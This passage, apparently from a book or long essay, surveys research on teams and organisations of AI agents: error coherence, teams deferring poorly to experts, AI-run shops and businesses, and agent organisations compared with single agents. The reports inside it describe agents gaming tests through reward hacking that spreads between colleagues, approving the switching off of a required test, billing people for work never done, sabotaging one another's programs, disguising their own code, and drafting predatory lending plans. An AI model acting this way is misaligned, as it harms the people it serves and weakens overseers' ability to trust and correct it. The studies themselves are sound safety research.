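Averaging several attempts makes errors more coherent. Hägele and colleagues had o4-mini answer each of a set of difficult science questions 320 times, then averaged the answers in batches of up to 32. As theory predicts, the variance was inversely proportional to the batch size, while the bias stayed the same.

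In the table's last row, averaging nine independent answers would cut the variance from 9 to 1 and leave the squared bias at 16. The total error would fall from 25 to 17, and error incoherence from 36% to 6%. The model would be more accurate and more coherent, but averaging more answers would never bring the error below 16.

Shared errors limit a vote in the same way. Bias is the part of the error that all the attempts share, and here it makes up 64% of the total. With a correlation of 0.64, the formula for the effective number of voters gives at most 1/0.64, or about 1.6, independent attempts. Averaging its members' estimates therefore helps a group when their errors are incoherent, because only incoherent errors cancel.

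Averaging is also impractical for many actions. A company can average nine analysts' sales forecasts, but it can't launch a product nine times and keep the average result. Hägele and colleagues note that AI agents acting in the world have the same problem, because they usually can't start over from the same point. They expect other ways of correcting errors to help too.

### Criticism of the measure

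RobertM's main objection is that error incoherence describes how a model's errors divide between bias and variance, not how often or how badly it fails. A model with a tiny variance and an even smaller bias would count as almost completely incoherent although it hardly ever goes wrong, while a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer would count as perfectly coherent. Sohl-Dickstein accepts the second example, but replies to the first that such a model would still be safer than one dominated by bias, because its occasional failures would not all be in the same direction.

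The problem is especially clear for tasks with only two outcomes. Hägele and colleagues gave each software test a score of 1 if the model's code passed and 0 if it failed. If the code passes with probability p, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which equals p. On a single test, a model that succeeds 95% of the time is therefore 95% incoherent, while one that succeeds 5% of the time is only 5% incoherent. This makes the measure a poor guide to whether a capable agent is a hot mess in the ordinary sense. It doesn't explain why longer attempts were more incoherent, however, since they were not more successful.

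RobertM also accused the paper of selective emphasis, because in most of the experiments larger models were no less coherent than smaller ones. Sohl-Dickstein replied that greater intelligence went with greater incoherence in two of the three settings the paper highlights. One of these is his own 2023 survey and the other is the experiment with small models imitating a program, while the evidence from full-sized language models is mixed.

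One of the researchers conceded in the discussion that the word "coherence" had confused readers, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. They revised their summary, and Sohl-Dickstein apologised for writing the first version hastily.

Some variation is deliberate. Another commenter observed that the best strategy in many games is to choose moves at random, so that opponents cannot predict them. A tax office that picks some of its audits at random is following good policy for the same reason, but it would be rated incoherent on a test that required it to pick the same firms every time.

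Kinne (2026) objects in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* that the measure needs a known right answer, so it cannot detect a system whose answers stay consistent but gradually stop matching reality. GM's engineers had this kind of problem when they were consistently wrong about stalls.

Even truly incoherent errors can have different causes. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* (2026) distinguishes between an agent that loses track of something it read earlier, one that never looks for the information it needs, and one that has the information but weighs its goals badly. The post proposes testing for the first cause by repeating the crucial fact just before the agent decides. If this corrects the mistake, the agent had lost track of the fact. The author expects the first cause to be the most common, but has not run the test.

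### Measuring an organisation's errors

Hägele and colleagues did not test any organisations. The only evidence about organisations in either study is the volunteers' rankings, which show that a few scientists associate intelligent institutions with incoherence. The rankings could reflect waste in large organisations, plans that are hard to follow, or an unrepresentative list of institutions.

Separating bias from variance could still help organisations that make the same kind of decision many times. An insurer could send copies of one claim, with an agreed correct payment of £10,000, to ten of its offices. If they all paid £8,000, they would probably share a faulty rule or habit, and averaging their decisions would not help. If they paid anything from £6,000 to £14,000 but £10,000 on average, the insurer would need to make its offices more consistent. Repeating this with many claims would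 show which problem was larger.

The test would miss contradictions between decisions. For example, a court whose majority verdicts contradict each other in the same way every time has no variance. The test also wouldn't work for most strategic decisions, because a company chooses a merger partner or a new product only once, and often nobody can agree afterwards on what the right choice would have been.

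## Teams of language models that do worse than their best member

Averaging several attempts by one AI model cancels some of its errors. But when different models work together, one may have much more knowledge than the rest, and averaging its answer with theirs can make the result worse. Pappu and colleagues tested whether teams of language models avoid this by identifying the member with the most knowledge and following it.

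Each team had four models, with no leader and no assigned roles. Each model first answered alone and then told the others its answer. The team discussed the problem for four rounds, speaking in a random order each time. Each model then answered again, and the majority view became the team's answer.

In three tasks borrowed from psychology, the researchers chose which model would be the expert. In *NASA Moon Survival* and *Lost at Sea*, a team ranks 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon or a fire on a yacht. The researchers gave one model official experts' reasoning about every item. The third task was a version of the student president problem with four candidates, in which they gave one model all the facts that the others lacked. The teams used two inexpensive models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, either separately or together.

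The researchers also used 100 questions from each of five standard benchmarks: MMLU Pro (many academic subjects), GPQA Diamond (advanced science), SimpleQA (short factual questions), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard specialist questions) and MATH-500 (mathematics). These teams mixed stronger and weaker models, and some included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The expert on each question was a model that had answered it correctly, so the expert could change from one question to the next.

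### The relative synergy gap

Pappu and colleagues measure how far a team falls short of its best member as a share of that member's score:

relative synergy gap = (best member's score − team's score) / best member's score.

If the best member scores 80% and the team scores 68%, the gap is 15% of the best member's score. A gap of zero means the team matched its best member.

The ranking tasks are scored by error, which is the total number of places by which the items are out of position. A lower score is better, so the gap is the team's error minus the expert's, divided by the expert's. If the expert's error is 20 and the team's is 30, the gap is 50%.

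On the benchmarks, Pappu and colleagues compared teams with an ideal-pooling baseline instead of their best member. This baseline counts a question as correct if at least one member got it right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the team scored 28% and its best model, GPT-5, scored 29%, while the baseline was 47.5%. In relative terms, the team scored 41.1% below the baseline but only 3.4% below GPT-5.

To find out why teams fall short, the researchers ran each task with and without telling the team who the expert was. The *identification gap* is how much the team improves when told, which measures the loss from not knowing whom to follow. The *leveraging gap* is how much worse than the expert the team still does, which measures the loss from not following a known expert. In *Lost at Sea*, naming the expert cut the team's average error from 31.8 to 30.6, but the team still did roughly 10 points worse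 than the expert alone. The leveraging gap therefore accounted for nearly all the loss.

### Teams with one planted expert

| Average ranking error | Expert alone | Team of four experts | Team with one expert, not named | Team with one expert, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA Moon Survival | 15.0 | 16.2 | 25.1 | 25.4 |
| Lost at Sea | 21.4 | 19.1 | 31.8 | 30.6 |
| Student president | 2.6 | 1.8 | 6.1 | 4.6 |

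Naming the expert made almost no difference on the survival tasks, even though the other members were told to start from the expert's complete ranking and avoid averaging. The teams still did far better than a random ordering of the 15 items, which has an average error of about 75. They also did at least as well as their average member.

When all four members had the expert's information, the team did about as well as a single expert. It fell well behind only when three members lacked that information, so discussion itself did not cause the errors.

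Pappu and colleagues also used a program that rewrites instructions and keeps the versions that work best. On the Moon task, its instructions reduced the team's error from 23.2 to 16.8, two-thirds of the way to the expert's error of 13.6 when working alone. The instructions told the other members that copying the expert exactly was the safest strategy. Pappu and colleagues object that this removes the point of having a discussion, but it does show that the models could defer to an expert if the instructions were forceful enough.

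In another version of the tasks, the researchers divided the expert information among all four members and told the team who knew what. They compared the team with a single model that had all the information, which no team member had. The gaps therefore measure a failure to pool facts, as HiddenBench does, not whether a team did worse than its best member. On the student president task, naming each member's area of expertise reduced the gap from 66% to 17%, with a standard error of 18 percentage points, so there may have been no gap left.

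Larger teams fell further behind their expert. Pappu and colleagues compared teams of two, four and eight on all three tasks and found correlations of 0.32 to 0.59 between team size and the shortfall. But each team had only one expert, so every extra member was less well informed. The result might not hold if teams grew by adding experts.

### The benchmark results

| Percentage correct | MMLU Pro | GPQA Diamond | SimpleQA | Humanity's Last Exam | MATH-500 |
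|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average member | 77.3 | 67.3 | 38.3 | 17.6 | 51.0 |
| Best member | 86.5 | 78.0 | 52.0 | 29.0 | 73.5 |
| Vote without discussion | 83.0 | 73.0 | 44.0 | 14.0 | 61.0 |
| Team, expert not named | 86.0 | 76.0 | 51.0 | 28.0 | 63.0 |
| Team, expert named | 86.0 | 83.0 | 60.0 | 36.0 | 75.0 |
| Ideal pooling | 91.8 | 88.8 | 62.3 | 47.5 | 79.0 |
| Relative synergy gap, expert not named | 6.3 | 14.4 | 18.1 | 41.1 | 20.3 |

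The gaps of 6.3% to 41.1% make the teams look much worse than they were. Teams that were not told which model was the expert came within two percentage points of their best model on four of the five benchmarks. With 100 questions, a score near 75% has a standard error of about four points, so differences this small could easily be chance. The only large shortfall was on MATH-500, where the team scored 10.5 points below its best model.

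Discussion often helped the better models prevail. On Humanity's Last Exam, a simple vote did worse than the average member because three weaker models could outvote GPT-5. Discussion doubled the team's score from 14% to 28%, presumably because GPT-5 persuaded the others on many questions. On MATH-500, discussion added only two points. The best model on that team was GPT-4o-mini, and two of its three teammates were right less than 40% of the time.

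Telling teams which model was the expert helped on every benchmark except MMLU Pro. On the other four, teams then scored higher than their best model, and on GPQA Diamond, SimpleQA and MATH-500 this closed more than half of the gap to ideal pooling. So on those three benchmarks, teams had more trouble identifying the expert than following it. Pappu and colleagues' conclusion that teams mainly fail to use expertise fits the survival tasks much better. The shortfalls of 6.3% to 41.1% that they report for teams that knew who the expert was come from teams that did not know. When teams were told, the largest shortfall was 24%.

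A real team could not get this help, because the researchers used the correct answers to choose the expert. But on Humanity's Last Exam, the teams got at least one question in nine wrong even though the researchers had pointed them to a member with the right answer.

Ideal pooling is a demanding standard because it also counts lucky guesses. If four models guess at random on a question with four options, at least one of them will be right 68% of the time, but discussion would not reveal which guess was correct. Pappu and colleagues tried two other forms of discussion, including one that let models stay silent when they had nothing to add, and neither reached ideal pooling. This failure is only weak evidence that the teams wasted knowledge, since even an excellent team would probably fall short.

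### How teams dilute their expert's view

In one discussion of the Moon task, the expert refused to move a portable heater up the list, explaining that the crew would be on the sunlit side and that their spacesuits controlled the temperature. Another model called these points valid but still proposed moving the heater to eighth place as a compromise.

Pappu and colleagues used the model Gemini 3.0 Pro to count such exchanges in about 30 conversations per task, from teams that knew who the expert was. Two people checked 50 conversations and agreed with 94% of its labels. Teams whose non-experts proposed more compromises fell further behind the expert on the Moon task (correlation 0.55) and the student president task (0.69). Teams did better when non-experts deferred and worse when the expert conceded. There was no significant relationship on *Lost at Sea*.

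These correlations do not prove that compromise caused the errors. Members who start further from the expert's ranking have more to argue about, so they may propose more compromises and also end up with a worse result. But telling models to copy the expert reduced the error on the Moon task, which supports the researchers' explanation.

Combining views often makes sense if the expert's view gets enough weight. In the earlier example, one person's estimates typically miss by 1 kg and four other people's miss by 4 kg. A plain average did worse than the best person, but giving that person 80% of the weight and each of the others 5% reduces the typical error to 0.9 kg, slightly better than the best person alone.

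Equal weights can also work if the members' abilities are similar enough. With independent errors, a team of four that averages its estimates beats its expert as long as the others' typical error is less than √5 (about 2.2) times the expert's. If the other three all make the same error, the limit falls to about 1.3. In a team of eight where the other seven all make the same error, it falls to about 1.1. A team of one expert and several copies of a less informed model is therefore likely to get worse as it grows, because the copies tend to share their errors.

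Pappu and colleagues suspect that models compromise because their developers train them to be agreeable, but they did not compare the models with versions that lacked this training.

### Resistance to sabotage

Giving everyone a similar say can also protect a team from a member who tries to harm its result. In a separate test on the two survival tasks, Pappu and colleagues gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to make the team's result worse. No other member had special information. Errors rose only slightly, whatever the team's size.

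Averaging would explain this. Suppose three of four members have the correct ranking of the 15 items and the saboteur reverses it. An item that belongs in place r gets an average position of 0.75r + 0.25(16 − r), or 4 + 0.5r. This increases with r, so the items stay in the correct order despite the saboteur. But a lone expert also has only a quarter of the influence, so three teammates who share a mistake can cancel out most of what the expert knows.

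The test was small, with three runs for each condition, and the saboteur had no special status. A team that copies the member it believes to be the expert could lose this protection if that member were the saboteur.

### How well human teams defer to experts

Pappu and colleagues contrast their results with human teams, which they say reliably match their expert once they know who it is. They did not test any people themselves, but relied on papers published in 1982, 1983 and 2002. The gap between the expert and the other members may have been larger or smaller in those experiments than in their own.

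Knowing who the expert is seems to help people. Baumann and Bonner (2013), in *Is Your Team Using Its Biggest Resource?*, report that groups whose members know who is an expert at what discuss information more thoroughly, weigh it more appropriately and generally perform better than groups that don't know. But this comparison doesn't show that the informed groups match their expert.

In other experiments, people behaved much like the language models. In Denmark, Iran and China, people working with a partner gave each other's opinions nearly equal weight, even after feedback had shown that one of them was more competent. Paying them for joint accuracy did not change this. The student groups that Meslec and colleagues encouraged to build on their best member's ranking also did worse than that member, although they had to work out for themselves who it was. People can defer to experts, but it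 seems too strong to say that they do so reliably.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared people and language models on the same kind of task. Judges chose between two claims about an unfamiliar scientific topic before and after reading a debate between two AI models. Human panels that used weighted voting improved from 45.8% to 65.3% correct. Part of this gain came from reading the debate, since individual human judges also improved. No group procedure significantly improved the accuracy of language model panels.

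Panels made up of copies of one model also had trouble keeping correct minority views. Judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones, even when the judges with the right answer had been more confident. The opposite was true in panels of different models.

### Tests with newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated Pappu and colleagues' expert test with the much stronger models that have appeared since. The closest study is *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), by Wu, Pappu and colleagues, a team that includes two of the same researchers. It tested 19 models, including GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1, on tasks that each model could solve alone.

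The leading models were good at getting information. When a teammate held the decisive fact without realising its importance, these models succeeded in 88% of tests, compared with 30% for models whose developers publish their weights.

They were much worse at defending a good answer. In one set of tasks, a model and a teammate divided supplies, and the model had to seek the highest combined score. The leading models always found the best division when they worked alone with all the facts. With a cooperative teammate, they accepted a worse division in only 6% of runs. When the teammate pressed for its own division and threatened to leave, they accepted it in 81% of runs. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, proposed a division worth 39 points and then agreed to one worth 37.

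Across all 19 models, in 86% of the runs in which a model gave in and failed, it had first objected at least once. Models that did better on the other teamwork tests also tended to concede more, so greater ability alone may not solve the problem. The loss was small, however, since the leading models' agreements still earned 95% of the best possible combined score on average. A model might also reasonably accept a slightly worse deal to avoid ending up with none.

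Wu and colleagues also found that several teammates can persuade a model when one cannot. When one teammate asked Claude Opus 5.5 to approve switching off a required software test, it agreed in 22% of runs. It agreed in 43% when 15 other teammates supported the request, and in 8% when those 15 were neutral. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon never agreed. The earlier teams resisted a single saboteur, but that is weak evidence that they would resist several, at least for some models.

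Two other studies compared mixed teams with their best model. In one, *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026), teams of three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google estimated the number of discs in a jar, judged research papers and forecast football results. Discussion made the teams' answers more accurate than the average of their initial answers, but the best model's own answers were more accurate still on all three tasks. The comparison was inconclusive in a fourth area.

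The best model was hard to choose in advance. Google's was the most accurate on the jar and the football but the least accurate on the papers, where Anthropic's was best. Someone who had picked Google's model for its success with the jar would have done worse on the papers than with the mixed team. A team can therefore be a sensible choice even if it does worse than its best member on every task, because people may not know beforehand which member will be best.

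*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) tested two combinations of small models. In six of eight comparisons, the mixed team did worse than a team made up only of its better model. On one set of hard questions, debate reduced the number that at least one member answered correctly. The experiment used 100 questions per task and one run, so the exact differences are uncertain.

### Teams that beat their best member

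In *AgentFugue* (2026), four different models worked on long research tasks and shared their findings through a common hub. The weaker models scored more than ten percentage points higher than they did alone, and even the strongest, Kimi K2.5, gained a few points. The models could use one another's discoveries without having to agree on an answer. The work also suited a team because it split into independent parts. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) found that adding agents speeds up work mainly when it can be divided this way.

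Groups of people can also beat their best member, especially when they can test their ideas. In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), participants had to work out which number each of ten letters stood for. They proposed sums written in letters, saw the answers and made guesses, which the experimenters marked right or wrong. Groups of three, four or five needed fewer attempts than the best of the same number of people working alone. The next result could expose a member's bad idea, so the group did not need to know who the expert was.

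*What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* describes an experiment without such feedback, in which pairs of people judged faint visual patterns and discussed their answers when they disagreed. Pairs whose members were similarly sensitive to the patterns were more accurate than their better member. When one member was much less sensitive than the other, the pair did not beat its better member.

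## Companies staffed by AI agents

Developers now organise AI agents like companies, with a boss and a division of labour, which the teams of models that answered test questions lacked. An *AI organisation* consists of several AI agents that have different roles, communicate and work towards a common goal.

### A shop with an AI chief executive

In 2025 Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs let an AI agent called Claudius, a version of Anthropic's model Claude, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. At first Claudius worked alone and lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes well below cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which Claudius was managed by a chief executive called Seymour Cash, an agent running on the same model. Cash set sales targets and announced that it had to approve every financial decision.

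Discounts then fell by about 80%, and the shop gave away half as many items. But Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. It refused over a hundred requests from Claudius to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many.

Anthropic gives no totals for the discounts and refunds, so it is unclear whether they cost the shop less than before. A refund returns the whole price and a discount only part of it, so a few more refunds could cancel the savings from many fewer discounts. For example, if the number of $2 discounts fell from 100 to 20 while the number of $10 refunds rose from 10 to 30, the shop would save $160 on discounts but lose another $200 on refunds. Anthropic thinks the business may have started making money "in spite of the CEO".

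Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots, which limited its value as a supervisor. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Two agents that each miss 30% of bad deals will both miss 9% of them if their errors are independent, but about 26% if their errors have a correlation of 0.8.

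A written procedure helped more than Cash did. In the first phase, Claudius had answered requests for new products with low prices and optimistic delivery times. Anthropic now made it check both with its research tools before replying. Prices and delivery times increased but became more realistic. The procedure probably helped more because it brought in facts from suppliers, while Cash mostly added a second opinion from the same model.

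Anthropic also added an agent called Clothius to design and order T-shirts, hats and other merchandise. Many of its products made a decent profit, and Claudius could concentrate on food and drinks. Anthropic attributes this success partly to the clear separation of roles. But Clothius also had its own design tools and sold products people wanted, so the shop might have done as well if Claudius had been given those tools instead.

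The shop mostly stopped having loss-making weeks, but too much changed at once to say why. Anthropic switched to newer models, rewrote the instructions, gave Claudius a customer database and a web browser, and showed it what each item had cost. Claudius could also collect payment before ordering. Andon Labs bought a laser engraver, which made it easier to profit from tungsten cubes. Employees also grew tired of pressing for discounts. A better test of the chief executive, Cash, would have been to alternate weeks with and without it while keeping everything else the same.

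Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a later experiment that did vary the management while keeping the task the same. Groups of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game. The researchers told some groups to form their own teams, gave others a list of teams to form, and put a chief executive in charge of each of the rest. The instructions made little difference, but all the games were bad, so the experiment could not show whether a chief executive helps agents that are capable of the task.

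The agents' behaviour varied more between models than between management structures. Agents running on two older models often wrote conflicting code and then abandoned it. Agents on two newer models avoided this mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Claude Sonnet 5 agents often worked on the same files and still combined most of their work.

### Newer AI-run businesses

Andon Labs has since moved on to shops and cafés, where a lead agent directs others that handle purchasing, customers and deliveries, according to *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson said he doesn't think humans could run the vending machine business much better. But when about 25 Fortune journalists gave one of the company's agents dozens of orders at once, it lost track of several and recorded items as bought when they weren't. It then ordered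 everything the night before the journalists' conference.

AI-run businesses that have to find their own customers have done badly. In December 2026 Andon Labs published a trial in which Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses and ran them for 77 hours. Each business had $1,000 and could create extra agents to help (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). All 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89 per business, but sold nothing. A business offering same-day funeral programmes made two sales and lost $503 (Andon Labs, *Make Me a Million-Bench*). Few human founders would make a profit in 77 hours either, so the trial is weak evidence of how the models compare with people.

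Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a similar trial, in which seven agents were each given $300, a computer and instructions to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they earned nothing. One of them, Qwen 3.8, billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done, and it was working alone, which shows that an agent can misbehave without colleagues.

None of these trials ran the same business both with a single agent and with several, so they can't show whether organising agents makes them better or worse.

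### Single agents against AI organisations

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single AI agents with organisations of agents on 12 tasks in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. The team included Sohl-Dickstein, who had surveyed scientists about how coherent institutions are. In each main comparison, the single agent and every member of the organisation ran on the same model.

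Ten tasks were consultancy jobs, which the researchers modelled on conduct that US agencies had punished. In one, a bank wants to raise its profits from lending. The task resembles the case of Countrywide Financial, which paid $335 million to settle claims that it had charged minority borrowers more. The organisation's managers, specialists and interns e-mailed one another, and a communication director wrote the final proposal. The single agent received the same request and a list of the roles, and had to imagine a discussion among them before writing its proposal.

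The other two tasks involved writing software. A project manager divided the work among programmers, who had to approve one another's code. One program had to pick 50 news articles that would attract as many views as possible without spreading misinformation. The other had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treatment cost eight times as much as discharge.

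Each result received a business score and an ethics score between 0 and 1. For the consultancy jobs, seven language models from different companies graded the proposals. The ethics questions came from Anthropic's published constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, so they tested whether the organisation kept to the standards that Anthropic had trained its members to follow. For the software, Shen and colleagues based the business score on views and treatment costs, and the ethics score on the shares of misinformation and missed sepsis cases.

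The table shows how much higher or lower the organisations scored than single agents.

| | Opus 4.1: business | Opus 4.1: ethics | Opus 4.5: business | Opus 4.5: ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News articles | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

Each organisation's members were all copies of one model, so the average-member and best-member baselines are nearly the same. With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations beat both baselines on the business goal but fell below both on ethics.

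The bank's most profitable customers included poorer households and some minority communities, who often extended their loans or paid late fees, and the bank wanted more of them. A single agent refused to target them and proposed financial education and clearer fees instead. An organisation of agents proposed targeting postcodes with household incomes below $45,000, designing loans that customers would refinance every 18 months, and preparing documents to defend the plan to regulators. On this task, Shen and colleagues give the single agent 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, and the organisation 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

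### How much of the gap comes from refusals

A refusal gets a perfect ethics score, and single agents refused more often than the organisations. On the original seven-point scale, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics. They still scored 2.27 points higher when refusals were excluded, so refusals explain about 22% of the gap. Single agents also wrote less harmful proposals when they didn't refuse. When asked how to expand a social media company, for example, they scored 6.53 for ethics, compared with 3.41 for the organisations.

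Refusals may explain more of the difference in business scores. The graders had to mark down any proposal that replaced the client's problem with a more ethical one, so the single agent's answer to the bank was bound to score badly, even if the agent could have written the harmful plan. The higher business scores therefore reflect greater willingness to do the job as well as any greater ability.

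Shen and colleagues also had people rate 74 of the proposals, to check that the language models weren't simply rewarding cautious wording. The raters didn't know whether one agent or several had written each proposal, and they judged what would happen if a company followed it. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents an average of 0.72 and organisations 0.38. The language models had given the same proposals 0.85 and 0.42. The raters were not experts in ethics, and only one person rated each proposal, but their ratings support the main result.

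### How an organisation loses its members' standards

Dividing the work narrowed what each agent thought about. In the consultancies, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those that searched the web or projected revenue did their tasks without raising any. Single agents saw the whole request and explicitly considered its ethics. The same thing happened to GM's engineers, who studied engine stalls without asking how a stall affected the airbags.

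One pair of news programs illustrates the problem. The single agent reduced an article's ranking if it was likely to be false:

ranking = expected engagement × (1 − 0.7 × misinformation risk).

The client had asked for a selection of articles with less than 5% misinformation. In the single agent's ranking, an article that was certainly false kept only 30% of its score. In the organisation, one agent wrote documentation that promised to limit misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked articles higher the more false they seemed. Misinformation made up 88% of the organisation's selection, compared with 20% of the single agent's.

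The organisation's selection got 4.1 million views and the single agent's got 2.7 million. This was hardly a sign of the organisation's skill, because its ranking formula ignored expected views, apparently by mistake. The organisation's selection got more views because the researchers had given false articles higher view counts, on average, than true ones.

Agents that did raise concerns often had little effect. In the consultancies, other agents ignored their e-mails and then stopped writing to them, so the objections might never reach the agent drafting the proposal. Some agents added warnings to a harmful plan instead of rejecting it. In the software teams, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the code. One reviewer approved a plan that maximised misinformation even though it had written a more balanced version itself.

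Bypassing agents who object weakens an organisation's standards. Suppose each of eight agents has a 60% chance of refusing a harmful job, independently of the others. If the willing agents can finish the job without the rest, the organisation refuses only when all eight do, which happens 1.7% of the time. If any agent could veto the job, the organisation would refuse 99.9% of the time. Copies of one model tend to agree, so the real figures would be less extreme. Vetoes would also block some harmless jobs. If each agent wrongly objected to 5% of them, eight agents with vetoes would block about a third.

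Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes another experiment in which agents with separate roles gradually produced false shared records, while a single agent in the same scenario did not. The author suspects that agents stick to their job descriptions and are reluctant to correct what earlier agents wrote. One proposed remedy is to make a single agent responsible for keeping the records accurate.

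### What narrowed the gap

Reorganising the agents did little to close the gap. Shen and colleagues tried 90 consultancies of three to 16 agents, with different hierarchies, roles and lines of communication. The number of agents instructed to ignore ethics mattered most. Adding a few such agents to an ordinary organisation lowered its ethics score without a matching gain in business. Simple forms of review did not close the gap either.

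Switching to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, helped more. The ethics gap nearly disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis tasks, but so did the organisations' business advantage, which suggests that much of the advantage came from doing things that single agents avoided. In the news task, the newer model made single agents and organisations more cautious by about the same amount, so the gap stayed the same.

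OpenAI's models did not show the same pattern. GPT-4.1 got low ethics scores whether it worked alone or in an organisation. GPT-5-mini did worse on business goals in an organisation, partly because its agents often failed to send e-mails in the right format. The abstract of an earlier version, *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, reported the result "across all settings". The later title replaced "are" with "can be", which fits the evidence better.

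### Cheating that spreads between agents

Members can also pick up bad behaviour from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with programming agents. Each agent had to write code that passed a set of tests, but one test expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade code designed to pass a particular test, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it deliberately wrote code that gave the wrong answer instead of failing the faulty test or reporting it.

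Most of the experiments used the model GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams that shared a record of their work, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had any colleague's work to copy. Vaid traced this to the team's instructions rather than to membership of a team. One sentence in the instructions said that the system would accept code that passed the tests. Single agents that read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team members that had an empty record and did not read it cheated in 4 of 68.

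In later rounds, 94% of agents that saw a colleague's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison probably exaggerates the influence of colleagues, because a problem that leads one agent to cheat may lead the next to cheat too. Vaid ran a better test by planting different numbers of accepted cheats in the record.

| Share of agents that cheated | No cheats in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
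|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 behaved differently. It saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

A visible cheat could encourage others by making cheating seem acceptable or by showing them how to do it. Vaid's results suggest that both matter. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, copying fell from 96% to 68%. When an AI reviewer judged the code, it rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them also cheated. A company that rejects bad work but leaves it on file may still teach its staff how to do it. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats would stop cheating from spreading.

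The effect partly carried over to new work. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the record was now empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. Most of the effect disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, in which case 39% cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 others always submitted honest code. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of ordinary agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% in the first round to 30% in the fourth. The planted cheat can't have caused most of the early cases directly, because at most six of the 191 ordinary agents, or about 3%, were its neighbours. Seeing honest colleagues fail may explain some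 of the rest. In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest colleagues fail the faulty test, compared with none of those that saw an empty record.

Across all the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on a second programming problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so how much cheating spreads depends heavily on the task. Vaid tested only programming problems with one faulty test, and planted the first cheat in most experiments.

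Warnings worked best before the system accepted a cheat. When the record showed an unlabelled cheat and an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated. When the record marked the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite the same warning. With one unlabelled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two warnings. In Shen and colleagues' consultancies, by contrast, agents could leave objectors out of their e-mails, so a warning might never reach the agents that needed it.

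### Agents with conflicting orders

Even agents that follow their instructions can undermine each other if the instructions conflict. In another experiment, Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them. They shut down one another's programs, disabled accounts and disguised their own code to protect it. The airline's departments wanted the same thing even when they worked around each other, whereas each of these agents had a clear goal that the others didn't share.

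The models differed widely in how they ended the conflict. Most runs with the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended in a forced lockout or without a settlement. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, in which the agents often cleaned up the damage and asked a person to decide. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents instead agreed to keep whichever version ran best. In one of these, the agent writing in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two agents gave up the task their users had set them.

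## How to measure what a collective can do

Each experiment on AI organisations covered only a few kinds of work. Agents that run a shop badly together might still write good software together, so one job is not enough to judge a collective's intelligence. Psychologists had the same problem with human groups, so some gave groups something like an intelligence test.

### A general ability of groups

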